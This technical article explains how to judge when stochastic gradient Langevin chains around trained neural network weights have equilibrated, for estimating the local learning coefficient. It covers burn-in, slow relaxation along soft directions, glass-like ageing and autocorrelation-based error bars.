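# Detecting equilibration when sampling around trained network weights

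## What is sampled around trained weights, and what equilibration means there

Equilibration is the stage of a simulation in which a random process loses the influence of its starting point and settles into its long-run behaviour. The idea comes from computational physics. Physicists cannot list every arrangement of a liquid's molecules to calculate its average energy, so they simulate a small sample of the liquid and average the energy over the run. Molecular dynamics moves the particles according to the forces between them. Monte Carlo simulation proposes random changes and keeps or rejects each one by a rule that favours low energy. With either method, the average can be misleading if it includes the early period, when the particles are still near their starting positions.

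Researchers now run the same kind of simulation on a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They start from the trained weights, w*, move them randomly nearby, and average the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. From that average they infer the shape of the loss around w*. This measurement is a basic tool of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Timaeus, the research organisation that publishes the field's software library, *DevInterp* (2024), presents the field as an AI safety agenda that aims to detect, locate and eventually control that structure as it develops.

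### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The quantity that these researchers most often want is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take all the parameter settings near w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than some tolerance δ, and call their total volume V(δ). As δ falls towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of δ:

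V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some losses bring in an extra logarithmic factor, which leaves the exponent alone.)

Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two two-parameter losses. For w₁² + w₂², the settings within tolerance δ fill a disc of radius √δ. Its area is proportional to δ, so the LLC is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow as δ falls. Its area is proportional to δ^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 16 leaves a sixteenth of the disc's area but half of the cross's. A low LLC therefore means that a large volume of settings near w* stays within even a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues interpret this as low complexity because the LLC is about the number of extra bits needed to locate the low-loss region each time the tolerance halves.

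If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the LLC is d/2, half the parameter count. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC, because many changes to their weights hardly affect the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works through further small cases. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction in which it rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to the LLC, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one that does not affect it contributes nothing. The steepness of a quadratic direction does not change the LLC, but it strongly affects how long a simulation takes to measure the LLC.

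### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead construct a probability distribution over weights in which the average loss reveals the exponent. This is the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

L_n(w) is the average loss at weights w over a dataset of n examples. The factor nβ is the inverse temperature, and larger values concentrate the distribution more on weights with low loss. The second term is a Gaussian penalty on the distance between w and w*. The localization strength γ sets how tightly this penalty holds the distribution near w*.

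A short calculation explains why an average over this distribution recovers a volume exponent. If the volume with excess loss below δ grows as δ^λ, then the amount of volume at excess loss close to δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The distribution weights that volume by e^(−nβδ). The mean of δ under the product of the two is exactly λ/(nβ). Multiply the mean excess loss by nβ and λ comes back, which gives the estimator:

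λ̂ = nβ · ( mean of L_n(w) under p − L_n(w*) )

For the two small examples, the mean excess loss would be 1/(nβ) and 1/(4nβ). This calculation leaves out the Gaussian penalty and the difference between the loss on n examples and the loss on unlimited data. Lau and colleagues account for that difference by setting β to 1/log n, following earlier theory by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. Hoogland and colleagues found that this value forces very small steps when n is large, so they set nβ to m/log m instead, where m is the number of examples in each small batch. This is about 22 for their language models.

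Lau and colleagues, crediting LaMont and Wiggins, note that estimating a learning coefficient amounts to measuring a heat capacity by molecular dynamics. A system whose mean energy above its minimum is λ times the temperature has a heat capacity of λ. Both calculations therefore use the same average, which depends on the sampling path having settled.

### The chain

To average over the localized posterior, researchers need weights drawn from it. They produce them with a chain, a sequence of parameter settings in which each one comes from the one before by a random step. The usual rule is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011:

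w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇L_m(w_t) + γ · (w_t − w*) ] + √ε · η_t

At step t the program picks a mini-batch of m examples and computes ∇L_m(w_t), the gradient of the loss on that batch. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the γ term pulls them back towards w*. The step size ε scales both terms. The last term adds noise with variance ε to each weight, where η_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This noise keeps the weights from settling at the nearest minimum and spreads them out until the inward pull balances it.

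The procedure of Lau and colleagues starts the chain at w*. At each step the program records the mini-batch loss, which it already computes for the gradient, and then updates the weights. These losses form the loss trace. At the end the program averages the trace, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies by nβ. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method is practical for networks on which older samplers would be far too slow because they need the full dataset at every step.

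| | Molecular or Monte Carlo simulation | Chain around a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Positions of particles | Weights |
| What the distribution favours | Low energy | Low loss, close to w* |
| What controls the spread | Temperature | nβ and γ |
| What researchers average | Energy or another observable | Loss |
| Where the path begins | Random placement, a lattice, or an arrangement of minimal energy | w* |

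### Stationary distribution, equilibration and burn-in

A distribution is stationary for a chain if a point drawn from it still has that distribution after one update. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, trace how SGLD gets its stationary distribution. In continuous time, a process that drifts along half the gradient of log p, with added random noise, has p as its stationary distribution under fairly mild conditions. SGLD replaces continuous time with steps of size ε and the full gradient with a mini-batch estimate. Both replacements introduce error, so even a chain that has equilibrated may be sampling from a distribution slightly different from the localized posterior.

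Equilibration is the approach to the stationary distribution. If the same chain is run thousands of times from w*, with fresh noise each time, the runs all start at one point. After a few steps they form a small cloud, which widens and takes on the shape of the surrounding loss. The chain has equilibrated when the cloud stops changing, even though each run keeps moving. Averages taken from then on do not depend on where the runs began.

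Equilibration is thus a property of the distribution across many runs, but a researcher normally has only one run or a handful. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020), a guide to a family of molecular simulations, averages the energy over many replicate simulations with identical starting conditions. The average shows a marked initial transient before it relaxes to the true value. The same transient can be much harder to see in a single noisy run.

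A finite run also never quite reaches the exact stationary state. *Self-driven lattice-model Monte Carlo simulations of alloy thermodynamic* therefore concludes, for simulations of metal alloys, that any working definition of equilibrium needs a cutoff, and that the natural way to set it is by the precision the researcher wants. Averaging can start earlier if the LLC has to be right to within ten per cent than if it has to be right to within one per cent.

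Burn-in is the early part of a chain that the researcher throws away because it still depends on the start. With a chain of T steps and a burn-in of B steps, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of the recorded losses from step B + 1 to step T − loss at w* )

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the estimator, including its burn-in parameter B, to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Published studies have discarded between a fifth and nine-tenths of the chain as burn-in.

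Theory is of little help in choosing B. Hitchcock and Hoogland survey the proofs that SGLD converges and find that they require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, or similar restrictions. The loss of a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices, violates these conditions with as few as two layers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the assumptions behind the known convergence results typically fail for the networks of interest. Researchers therefore have no formula for calculating a sufficient burn-in from the size of a network, and have to judge from the chains themselves.

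### Curves over training

A single LLC estimate that is ten per cent too low may do no harm, but developmental interpretability relies mostly on comparing estimates. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at successive moments of training, then estimate the LLC at each one and study the curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the LLC as a signature of a model's effective complexity that researchers can use to observe developmental transitions and to compare two models with the same training loss.

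Hoogland and colleagues relied on LLC curves to divide training into stages of development. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller transformer (a standard network design for sequences) that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and set the stage boundaries at plateaus, where the slope was close to zero. The language model had five stages. In the first it learned which word fragments tend to follow which, in the second it learned common longer sequences, and in the third and fourth it built the circuit it uses to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

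A bias that shrinks every estimate by the same proportion would not move such boundaries, but a bias that varies between checkpoints can distort the curve. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true LLC of 100, and chains of equal length complete 95 per cent of their climb at the first but only 70 per cent at the second. The estimated LLC then falls from 95 to 70, and a reader would think the network had become simpler when only the sampler's speed had changed. A varying bias can also make a real rise look like a plateau.

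Common practice can leave chains too short to equilibrate at some checkpoints. For their image-recognition networks, Lau and colleagues chose the sampler settings in one calibration run per set of experiments and used them at every checkpoint so that the estimates would be comparable. Fixed settings remove one source of difference, but the landscape around the weights changes during training, and a chain that is long enough late in training may be too short earlier. Hoogland and colleagues tested their settings on a subset of earlier checkpoints because settings that behave well at the end of training can produce diverging estimates near the beginning. They also reused the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curves smoother by removing random scatter between neighbouring points. This does not correct the error if the chains all stop too soon, so a smooth curve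 is not evidence of equilibration.

Hoogland and colleagues found that most of their stages coincide with changes in behaviour and internal structure that they measured without sampling. We wouldn't expect an artefact of the sampler to line up with those changes. They also found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starts, but this is weaker evidence against an artefact, since the same sampler could make the same error each time.

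Newer methods also depend on equilibration. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) sets out the theory of susceptibilities, which measure how a posterior average responds to a small change in the data. A susceptibility is a covariance under the posterior, as is the Bayesian influence function, which relates the losses on individual examples to one another. A chain that has not equilibrated causes a different kind of error in these methods. If the losses on two examples both rise early in the chain, they will appear correlated because of that rise alone.

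### Starting at the bottom

Weight chains tend to approach equilibrium from below in energy, whereas physical simulations tend to approach it from above. Silvestri, Johnson and Murillo (2025), in *Adaptive Equilibration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, compare seven ways of placing the particles at the start of a simulated plasma. The simplest is to place each particle at a random point. Some particles then land almost on top of one another, and the expected number of such close pairs grows with the square of the number of particles. Their repulsion adds a large amount of energy, which the system must lose before measurement can begin. Averaging too early therefore gives an energy that is too high.

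Other physical simulations begin at low potential energy. Silvestri and colleagues also start from a regular lattice, and they mention the common practice of minimizing the energy before the run. If the substance should be a fluid, the lattice order has to dissolve, which can take a long time. A minimum-energy arrangement is the closest physical counterpart to w*. Heat has to spread the particles out from there, which raises the potential energy.

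For a weight chain this is the normal case. The chain starts where training ended, with the loss already low. The first recorded loss is the loss at w*, so its excess over the baseline is zero apart from mini-batch noise. The gradient there is also close to zero, so at first noise causes almost all of the movement. As the weights spread, the loss rises towards its equilibrium average. Losses recorded during this rise lower the mean, so the LLC estimate is too small.

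In a simplified case, the loss rises in a straight line for the first 1,000 steps and then stays level. Averaging over every step gives half the correct LLC if the run stops at step 1,000, three-quarters if it stops at step 2,000, and 95 per cent if it stops at step 10,000. Running longer therefore reduces the error only slowly, whereas discarding the first 1,000 steps as burn-in gives the correct LLC, up to noise, from any stretch of the level part. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* shows the same effect in a molecular simulation, where the running average over all the data is biased until the initial stretch is removed.

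An LLC estimate from a short chain is a lower bound only if the chain's length is the only source of error. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a step size makes the sampler numerically unstable and pushes the estimate up, sometimes without limit. They also describe chains that move into a region of lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. This second failure matters especially for checkpoints from the middle of training, where w* is not yet a minimum.

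### The flat-trace rule

The standard advice for telling when a weight chain has equilibrated comes from Lau and colleagues, who recommend increasing the number of steps until the loss stops rising and averaging only what comes after that point. The researcher can check this on a plot of the loss trace, which Lau and colleagues say "should truly be flat", since even a slow upward slope can accompany a significant underestimate. In their account, running longer than necessary takes more time but does not harm accuracy. If the step size ε is too small, the weights barely move, and a chain of ordinary length may end before it has equilibrated.

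Beginners in molecular simulation learn a very similar rule. *A concise introduction to molecular dynamics simulation* (2021) recommends plotting the total energy against time. In its example, the energy varies sharply at first and levels off after about 2.5 nanoseconds, and the last nanosecond of the run counts as equilibrium. In 2025, Silvestri and colleagues, writing for specialists, still called the choice of equilibration settings "largely heuristic".

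How flat the loss trace must be depends on nβ, because the estimator multiplies any remaining error in the mean loss by nβ. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 22 for language models, where an error of 0.046 in the mean loss shifts the LLC estimate by 1. In the larger tests of Lau and colleagues, with a million examples and β at 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, and an error of 0.000014 has the same effect. A slope too slight to notice on a plot scaled to the mini-batch noise can therefore matter a lot when the LLC is small.

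The choice of curve also matters. Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate of the LLC, averaged from the start of the chain, to detect chains that diverge, escape to lower loss or fail to converge. That estimate lags behind the loss. In the simplified case above, the loss is level from step 1,000 on, but the estimate is still rising slowly at step 10,000. Even a level loss is only indirect evidence that millions of weights have equilibrated. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* warns that the corresponding quantity in molecular simulation, an energy scaled by temperature, may not reveal every slow process. A weight chain may likewise still be drifting in directions that hardly affect the loss.

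The developers of these tools have said openly that using them takes a lot of judgement. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) call the estimates finicky and advise at least as much caution as in any other high-dimensional sampling problem, with close attention to chain diagnostics. Under known issues in version 1.2 of its library, Timaeus wrote that LLC estimation "is currently more of an art than a science" and would take "some time and pain" to get working reliably. Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) dropped that remark from version 2.0 of *DevInterp* and warn instead that all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings the user has to choose. Their main LLC function returns the loss at every step of every chain alongside the estimate.

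## How long a chain needs: stiff and soft directions

Near w* the loss rises steeply in some directions, which physicists call stiff, and gently in others, which they call soft. A chain can spread to its full width along a stiff direction within a few thousand steps and still need millions along a soft one. Both directions may add the same amount to the LLC, so the loss trace can look level while much of the LLC is still missing.

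### Relaxation in a quadratic well

Suppose the loss rises exactly quadratically around w*. One can then choose perpendicular directions along which the excess loss is a plain sum of terms ½hu², where u is the displacement along a direction and h is its curvature. (These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the curvatures are its eigenvalues.) The SGLD update splits in the same way. Leaving out mini-batch noise, and writing k = nβh + γ for the combined pull of the loss and the penalty, each direction follows its own rule:

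u_(t+1) = (1 − εk/2) · u_t + √ε · η_t

Each step shrinks the displacement a little and adds fresh noise with variance ε. Across many runs from w*, the average of u stays at zero but its variance v grows:

v_(t+1) = (1 − εk/2)² · v_t + ε

When εk is small, the variance gains ε at every step and loses about εk·v, so it stops growing at v = 1/k. On the way there it follows v_t ≈ (1/k) · (1 − exp(−εkt)). The mean excess loss in this direction is ½h·v_t, and the estimator multiplies that by nβ. At step t the direction therefore adds this much to the LLC estimate:

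½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · (1 − exp(−ε(nβh + γ)t))

The part before the last bracket is the direction's contribution at equilibrium. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the same expression, summed over all directions, for draws from the equilibrium distribution. A direction with curvature far above γ/(nβ) adds about 1/2, and one with curvature far below it adds almost nothing.

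The last bracket determines the rate of convergence. The loss in that direction has a gap to equilibrium that shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps, which is its relaxation time. The effect of the starting point on the displacement takes twice as long to shrink by the same factor, because the loss depends on the square of the displacement.

Early in a chain, a direction's contribution grows by about ½ε·nβh per step, in proportion to its curvature. Stiff directions therefore cause nearly all of the early rise visible on a plot.

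### Three directions and a nearly flat trace

The example below uses three hypothetical curvatures: 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Its sampler settings come from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025): ε = 0.00005, nβ = 30, γ = 0.01, and 4,000 steps, of which the first 2,500 are burn-in.

| Curvature | Relaxation time (steps) | Contribution at step 2,500 | At step 4,000 | At equilibrium |
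|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 670 | 0.488 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | about 65,000 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.484 |
| 0.0001 | about 1.5 million | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.115 |
| Sum | | 0.507 | 0.528 | 1.099 |

By the end of the burn-in, the stiff direction's contribution to the loss has almost reached its equilibrium value. The middle direction will eventually contribute nearly as much, but its contribution has risen only 4 per cent of the way. Averaging the loss from step 2,500 to step 4,000 gives an LLC of about 0.519, or 47 per cent of the equilibrium value.

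The remaining rise is too small to see by eye. The estimate climbs by 0.021 between steps 2,500 and 4,000, which corresponds to a rise of 0.0007 in the loss. The stiff direction alone makes a single chain's loss fluctuate by about 0.024, more than thirty times as much, and mini-batch noise adds to this. Averaging eight chains would reduce the fluctuation only to about 0.008.

Running the chain somewhat longer does not help much either. A chain with these curvatures reaches 90 per cent of the equilibrium value after about 240,000 steps and 95 per cent after about 1.1 million. The trace is almost flat for most of that time.

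### Why a larger step is no way out

Doubling the step size ε halves every relaxation time, but the stiffest direction limits how large ε can be. Each step multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − εk/2, and if εk exceeds 4 this multiplier falls below −1. The chain then overshoots w* by more at every step and diverges.

The estimate becomes inaccurate well before that point. Solving the variance rule without the small-step approximation gives an equilibrium variance of 1/(k(1 − εk/4)), which is too large by 4 per cent at εk = 0.15 and by a factor of two at εk = 2. The chain still settles, but at a loss that is too high.

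In the three-direction example, the step could be made 100 times as large. This would bring εk in the stiffest direction to 0.15 and cut the longest relaxation time to about 15,000 steps. Adding a fourth direction with curvature 100 rules out such an increase, because εk in that direction is already 0.15 at the original step size. A step 10 times as large would make the fourth direction's contribution 60 per cent too large, and a step 27 times as large would make the chain diverge.

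In general, suppose a researcher keeps εk at or below some ceiling a in the stiffest direction. The relaxation time in the softest direction is then at least

(1/a) · (nβh_max + γ)/(nβh_min + γ) steps.

When the penalty is weak, the required chain length is proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The inverse temperature cancels out of that ratio, so changing nβ does not shorten the required chain.

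Raising γ shortens the equilibration time, since no direction can take longer than 1/(εγ) steps to relax, but it also changes the distribution being sampled. With γ = 1 instead of 0.01, the slowest of the three directions relaxes in about 20,000 steps, and the equilibrium estimate is 0.60 instead of 1.10. The estimate is lower because the stronger penalty keeps the chain from moving far enough along the soft directions for them to raise the loss.

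### How many soft directions real networks have

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) summarise earlier measurements of curvature in trained networks, which found most values near zero and a few large outliers. They estimated the thirty largest curvatures of ResNet-18, an image classifier with millions of weights, and the largest was only about six times the thirtieth. A sixfold spread would be harmless for a sampler. The near-zero curvatures cause the difficulty, and they are also much harder to measure.

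LLC estimates also give a rough count of the stiff directions. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reports an LLC of about 39 for TinyStories-33M, a language model with some 33 million parameters. If all of those parameters were stiff and fully relaxed, the LLC would be over 16 million. About 80 such directions would give an LLC of 39. Nearly all the others are either flat or too soft to have registered in the chain, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

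Soft directions can keep an LLC estimate rising for a very long time. If a network has ten directions for every factor of ten in curvature, each tenfold increase in chain length lets about ten more directions reach equilibrium and adds about 5 to the estimate, until the penalty stops the growth near 1/(εγ) steps. The estimate rises as much between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as it did between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On an ordinary plot, the curve keeps getting flatter while still rising. Plotted against the logarithm of the step number, it is a straight line, so a logarithmic step axis helps when judging whether a trace is flat.

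### Directions in which the loss is not quadratic

The quadratic formula cannot hold far from w*. The softest direction in the illustration would have a standard deviation of about 9 units at equilibrium, which is a huge displacement for a network's weights. Ji and colleagues do mention, however, that chains under standard localization move each weight of the language model Pythia-1B by several times its magnitude. The approximation can fail even close to w*. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that symmetries and redundant parameters make the loss of a typical network degenerate, so one cannot assume it is quadratic near a minimum.

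For a direction in which the excess loss is c·w⁴, a scaling argument gives the relaxation time. At equilibrium nβ·c·w⁴ is of order 1, so w² is of order 1/√(nβc). Until the chain feels the walls of the well, noise alone moves it, and the variance after t steps is εt. The chain therefore reaches its equilibrium width after roughly

1/(ε√(nβc)) steps.

With the settings above, relaxation takes about 3,700 steps for c = 1 and about 370,000 for c = 0.0001. Making the direction 10,000 times gentler therefore makes relaxation 100 times longer, compared with 10,000 times longer in a quadratic direction with negligible penalty. If the loss along a soft quadratic direction bends upward further out, the chain can relax sooner than the quadratic formula predicts, because it reaches the steeper region before it spreads as far as a purely quadratic loss would allow.

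One drawback specific to quartic directions is that their contribution to the LLC starts rising late. While the chain is still spreading freely, the average of w⁴ is 3(εt)², so the contribution grows as the square of the step number. With c = 0.0001, it is only 0.0004 at step 4,000, compared with 1/4 at equilibrium, and a researcher can't see the coming rise from the slope of the trace at that point.

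The other drawback appears at large nβ. The stiffest direction limits the step size ε to a ceiling proportional to 1/(nβ), while the relaxation time of a quartic direction shrinks only as 1/√(nβ), so the number of steps a quartic direction needs grows as √(nβ). If ε stays at its ceiling, raising nβ from 30 to the roughly 72,000 used in the larger tests of Lau and colleagues would make a quartic direction take about 49 times as many steps.

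The loss c·w₁²w₂² has a cross-shaped low-loss region. On an arm, at a distance w₁ from the centre, the loss is quadratic across the arm with curvature 2c·w₁², and this one stiff direction adds about 1/2 to the LLC at any point along the arm. The loss therefore rises mostly as the chain leaves the centre, on the same time scale as in the quartic case, or a few thousand steps for c = 1. Spreading along the arms takes on the order of 1/(εγ) steps, or 2 million here, because the weights have to diffuse until the penalty stops them at a distance of about 1/√γ.

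In such a landscape, the LLC estimate can be nearly right long before the weights have equilibrated, while a quantity that depends on the position along the arm would still be badly wrong. The curvatures at w* alone are also not enough to judge the step-size limit, because the curvature across an arm is zero at w* but 200 at a distance of 10, where εk is 0.3.

### Slow relaxation in glasses

Physicists have long studied systems whose relaxation times span many orders of magnitude, such as glasses. A glass is a liquid that cooled so fast that its molecules stopped rearranging before they reached equilibrium. To study one, physicists let it run for a waiting time t_w and then measure how far it moves during a further time t. At equilibrium this distance depends only on t, but in a glass it also depends on t_w. This dependence is called ageing, and it means that the longer the glass has already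 run, the longer it takes to move away from its current state.

When a chain has a wide range of curvatures, its loss at step t is rising mainly because of directions whose relaxation time is around t steps. The time it still seems to need therefore grows with its age, as in a glass. The cause could be soft directions, as in the calculation above, or barriers, which are ridges of high loss that the chain must cross. Barriers would be much worse, because the time to cross one generally grows exponentially with its height and can't be determined from the local curvature.

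Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for both in ordinary training. They trained four networks, with between about 60,000 and 300 million weights, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes mini-batch gradient steps without the added noise of SGLD. They measured the mean squared displacement of the weights after different waiting times and compared it with a standard model of a glass. While the loss was falling, the networks aged. When the loss approached zero, the ageing stopped. From then on, once the researchers divided out the changing strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different waiting times fell on top of one another, as they should in a process that is nearly stationary. (The exception was ResNet-18, which did not run long enough to reach this stage cleanly.)

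They attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, not to barriers. The networks reached the bottom of the landscape, whereas the model glass stays trapped above it. Ageing also appeared in a wide one-layer network that theory suggests has no barriers. When they cut that network to ten hidden units, its loss no longer reached zero and its displacement curves developed the plateau typical of a glass. They conjecture that overparametrised networks are in an easy phase and underparametrised ones in a glassy phase. Large language models do not reach zero loss on their training text, so it is unclear which of these results applies to them.

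*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question in a small transformer that groks, meaning it memorises its training examples first and generalises only much later. The weights' net movement over 20 epochs (passes through the training data) fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first hundred epochs and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. The researchers also copied the network at different points in training, gave each copy its own tiny noise, and tracked how similar the copies remained. Copies made at the start of training drifted apart in two stages, with a plateau between them. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time.

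Chan and colleagues interpret this as glass-like arrest. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.00001, and 10,000 random steps of that size would move a weight by only about 0.001, so the high correlation among the late copies is partly to be expected. Their intervention is more informative. Randomly swapping about 1 per cent of the weights within a layer whenever the path became too straight made the network generalise substantially earlier, and strong random noise had a similar effect. The slow phase apparently ended as soon as something moved the weights, so a chain, which adds noise at every step, should be less prone to this kind of arrest than noiseless training.

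Theorists often treat ageing by dividing a system into fast and slow parts. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), for example, assumes that the fast part is locally at equilibrium while the slow variables are effectively frozen. The three-direction chain is in this state at step 4,000. Its stiff direction would pass any test of equilibrium, but the two softer ones are still close to where they started.

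The division between stiff and soft directions may also run between layers. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) reports correlation functions for each layer and sorts the layers into "liquid" and "solid", which relax differently. If chains around trained weights behave the same way, an LLC estimate restricted to one layer could need a different burn-in from an estimate for the whole network.

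### Weights that keep moving after the loss has settled

A network's weights keep moving if training continues long after its performance has stopped improving. Kunin and colleagues resumed training five standard image classifiers for ten more epochs. The step size stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting weights grew as a power of the number of steps. The exponent is 1 in ordinary diffusion (Brownian motion), but here it depended on the learning rate, batch size and momentum, so it reflects the training procedure as much as the loss landscape. A higher learning rate could slow the overall movement by making the weights oscillate.

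SGD also treats soft directions differently from SGLD. Kunin and colleagues assume that gradient noise is strongest in the stiff directions, which roughly cancels the stronger pull there. Their ResNet-18 did spread about equally along its first and thirtieth directions, despite a sixfold difference in curvature. SGLD adds equal noise in every direction, so with a weak penalty its variance would be six times as large along the softer of the two. The difference between the methods is greater still in a fully degenerate direction, where SGD can get stuck but a Bayesian learner would not (*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, 2026). One therefore cannot infer how long a chain needs from how the network moved in training.

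Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores. They conclude that large low-loss volumes trap SGD and slow its spread. For three small language models, the squared distance grew as a power of time, with exponents between about 0.64 and 0.98. For three image classifiers, the exponent was below 0.01, so the weights had almost stopped spreading.

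The power-law fits are very good, but they provide little evidence about the role of the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate the spectral dimension, the second quantity in their theory, by multiplying the measured exponent by the estimated LLC. The theory's prediction that this dimension never exceeds the LLC therefore means only that the squared distance grows no faster than in ordinary diffusion. They leave open how long SGD takes to equilibrate.

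Larger language models give the clearest evidence that the weights can move far while the loss changes little. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) followed five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, over 10,000 steps near the end of training. The squared distance in weight space grew as a power of the number of steps, with exponents between 0.83 and 1.1, close to ordinary diffusion. The squared distance between the probabilities that successive checkpoints assigned to 10,000 texts grew with exponents of only 0.15 to 0.33. They suggest that many different weight settings produce the same predictions, so the weights can travel a long way while the model's behaviour stays within a small region.

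This is a reason to record the chain's squared distance from w* along with the loss. In the quadratic well, each direction adds 1/(nβh + γ) to the squared distance at equilibrium, so soft directions dominate it, just as stiff directions dominate the early loss. In the three-direction illustration, the squared distance rises by about 50 per cent between steps 2,500 and 4,000, while the LLC estimate rises by 4 per cent. At step 4,000, the squared distance is about 0.5 per cent of its final value. However, a growing distance does not prove that the LLC estimate is too low, because perfectly flat directions add to the distance but not to the loss.

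## Autocorrelation: how many independent draws a chain contains

A chain moves the weights only slightly at each step, so each recorded loss is usually close to the one before. A thousand such losses therefore give a less precise average than a thousand independent ones would. The autocorrelation of the losses determines how much less precise the average is, and a researcher can use it to put an error bar on an LLC estimate.

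### From correlations to an error bar

In a chain that has equilibrated, the autocorrelation function ρ(t) is the correlation between the loss at one step and the loss t steps later, where t is called the lag. It equals 1 at lag 0 and normally falls towards 0 as the lag grows.

Suppose a researcher averages T losses, each with variance σ². The variance of their average is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of steps, divided by T². Each step paired with itself contributes σ². At lag t there are 2(T − t) ordered pairs, and each contributes σ²ρ(t). Altogether:

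variance of the average = (σ²/T) · [ 1 + 2 · Σ (1 − t/T) · ρ(t) ]

The sum runs over lags from 1 to T − 1. If the chain is much longer than the lags at which ρ(t) matters, the factor 1 − t/T is close to 1. The bracket then becomes the statistical inefficiency g = 1 + 2τ, where the autocorrelation time τ is ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) and so on. The standard error of the average is σ·√(g/T), the same as for T/g independent draws, so T/g is the effective sample size. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of e every 1,000 steps, g is about 2,000, and a chain of 100,000 steps is worth about 50 independent draws. (Many physicists add 1/2 to the autocorrelation time. The version in Wolff, in *Monte Carlo errors with less errors*, a standard reference for particle physicists, is τ + 1/2, so doubling it gives g.)

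The variance of the loss at equilibrium is roughly λ/(nβ)², so the standard error of the LLC estimate is about √(λg/T). With an LLC of 100, ten independent draws already give a standard error of 3.2.

Published chains can be short by this measure. Cullen and colleagues ran three chains, each with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws, using a step size of 0.0001, nβ = 30 and γ = 5. With these settings, the loss correlation in a quadratic direction with curvature 1 would shrink by a factor of e every 286 steps. That makes g about 570, so if every step counts as a draw, each chain contains roughly one independent draw of that direction's loss. Only directions with curvature above about 3 would relax within the burn-in. Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. They also average their main curve over 100 training seeds, which reduces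 the scatter but doesn't remove any shared bias.

### Where to stop summing

The true correlations are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate them from the trace and add up the estimates. Adding the estimates at every lag fails because the true correlation is almost zero at long lags, but each estimate still has a random error, and thousands of these errors outweigh the real correlations in the sum. With the most common estimator, summing over every lag always gives g = 0, whatever the data, because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero.

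The sum therefore has to end at some lag W, called the window. A small W leaves out real correlation and makes the error bar too small, while a large W adds noise. The simplest rule ends the sum just before the first negative estimate, because a negative value is probably noise.

A single correlation can also be truly negative, for instance in a chain that tends to overshoot. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, dealt with this by adding the correlations in adjacent pairs (lags 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). R Documentation's *Initial Sequence Estimators* gives the underlying theorem, which is that the pair sums of a reversible chain are always positive, decreasing and convex, meaning that they fall by less and less. A chain is reversible if, at equilibrium, it has the same statistics run backwards as forwards. The sum can end where an estimated pair sum is first not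 positive, and a stricter version also forces the pair sums to decrease smoothly. SGLD with a finite step and mini-batch gradients is not exactly reversible in general, so Geyer's rule is still reasonable for weight chains, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

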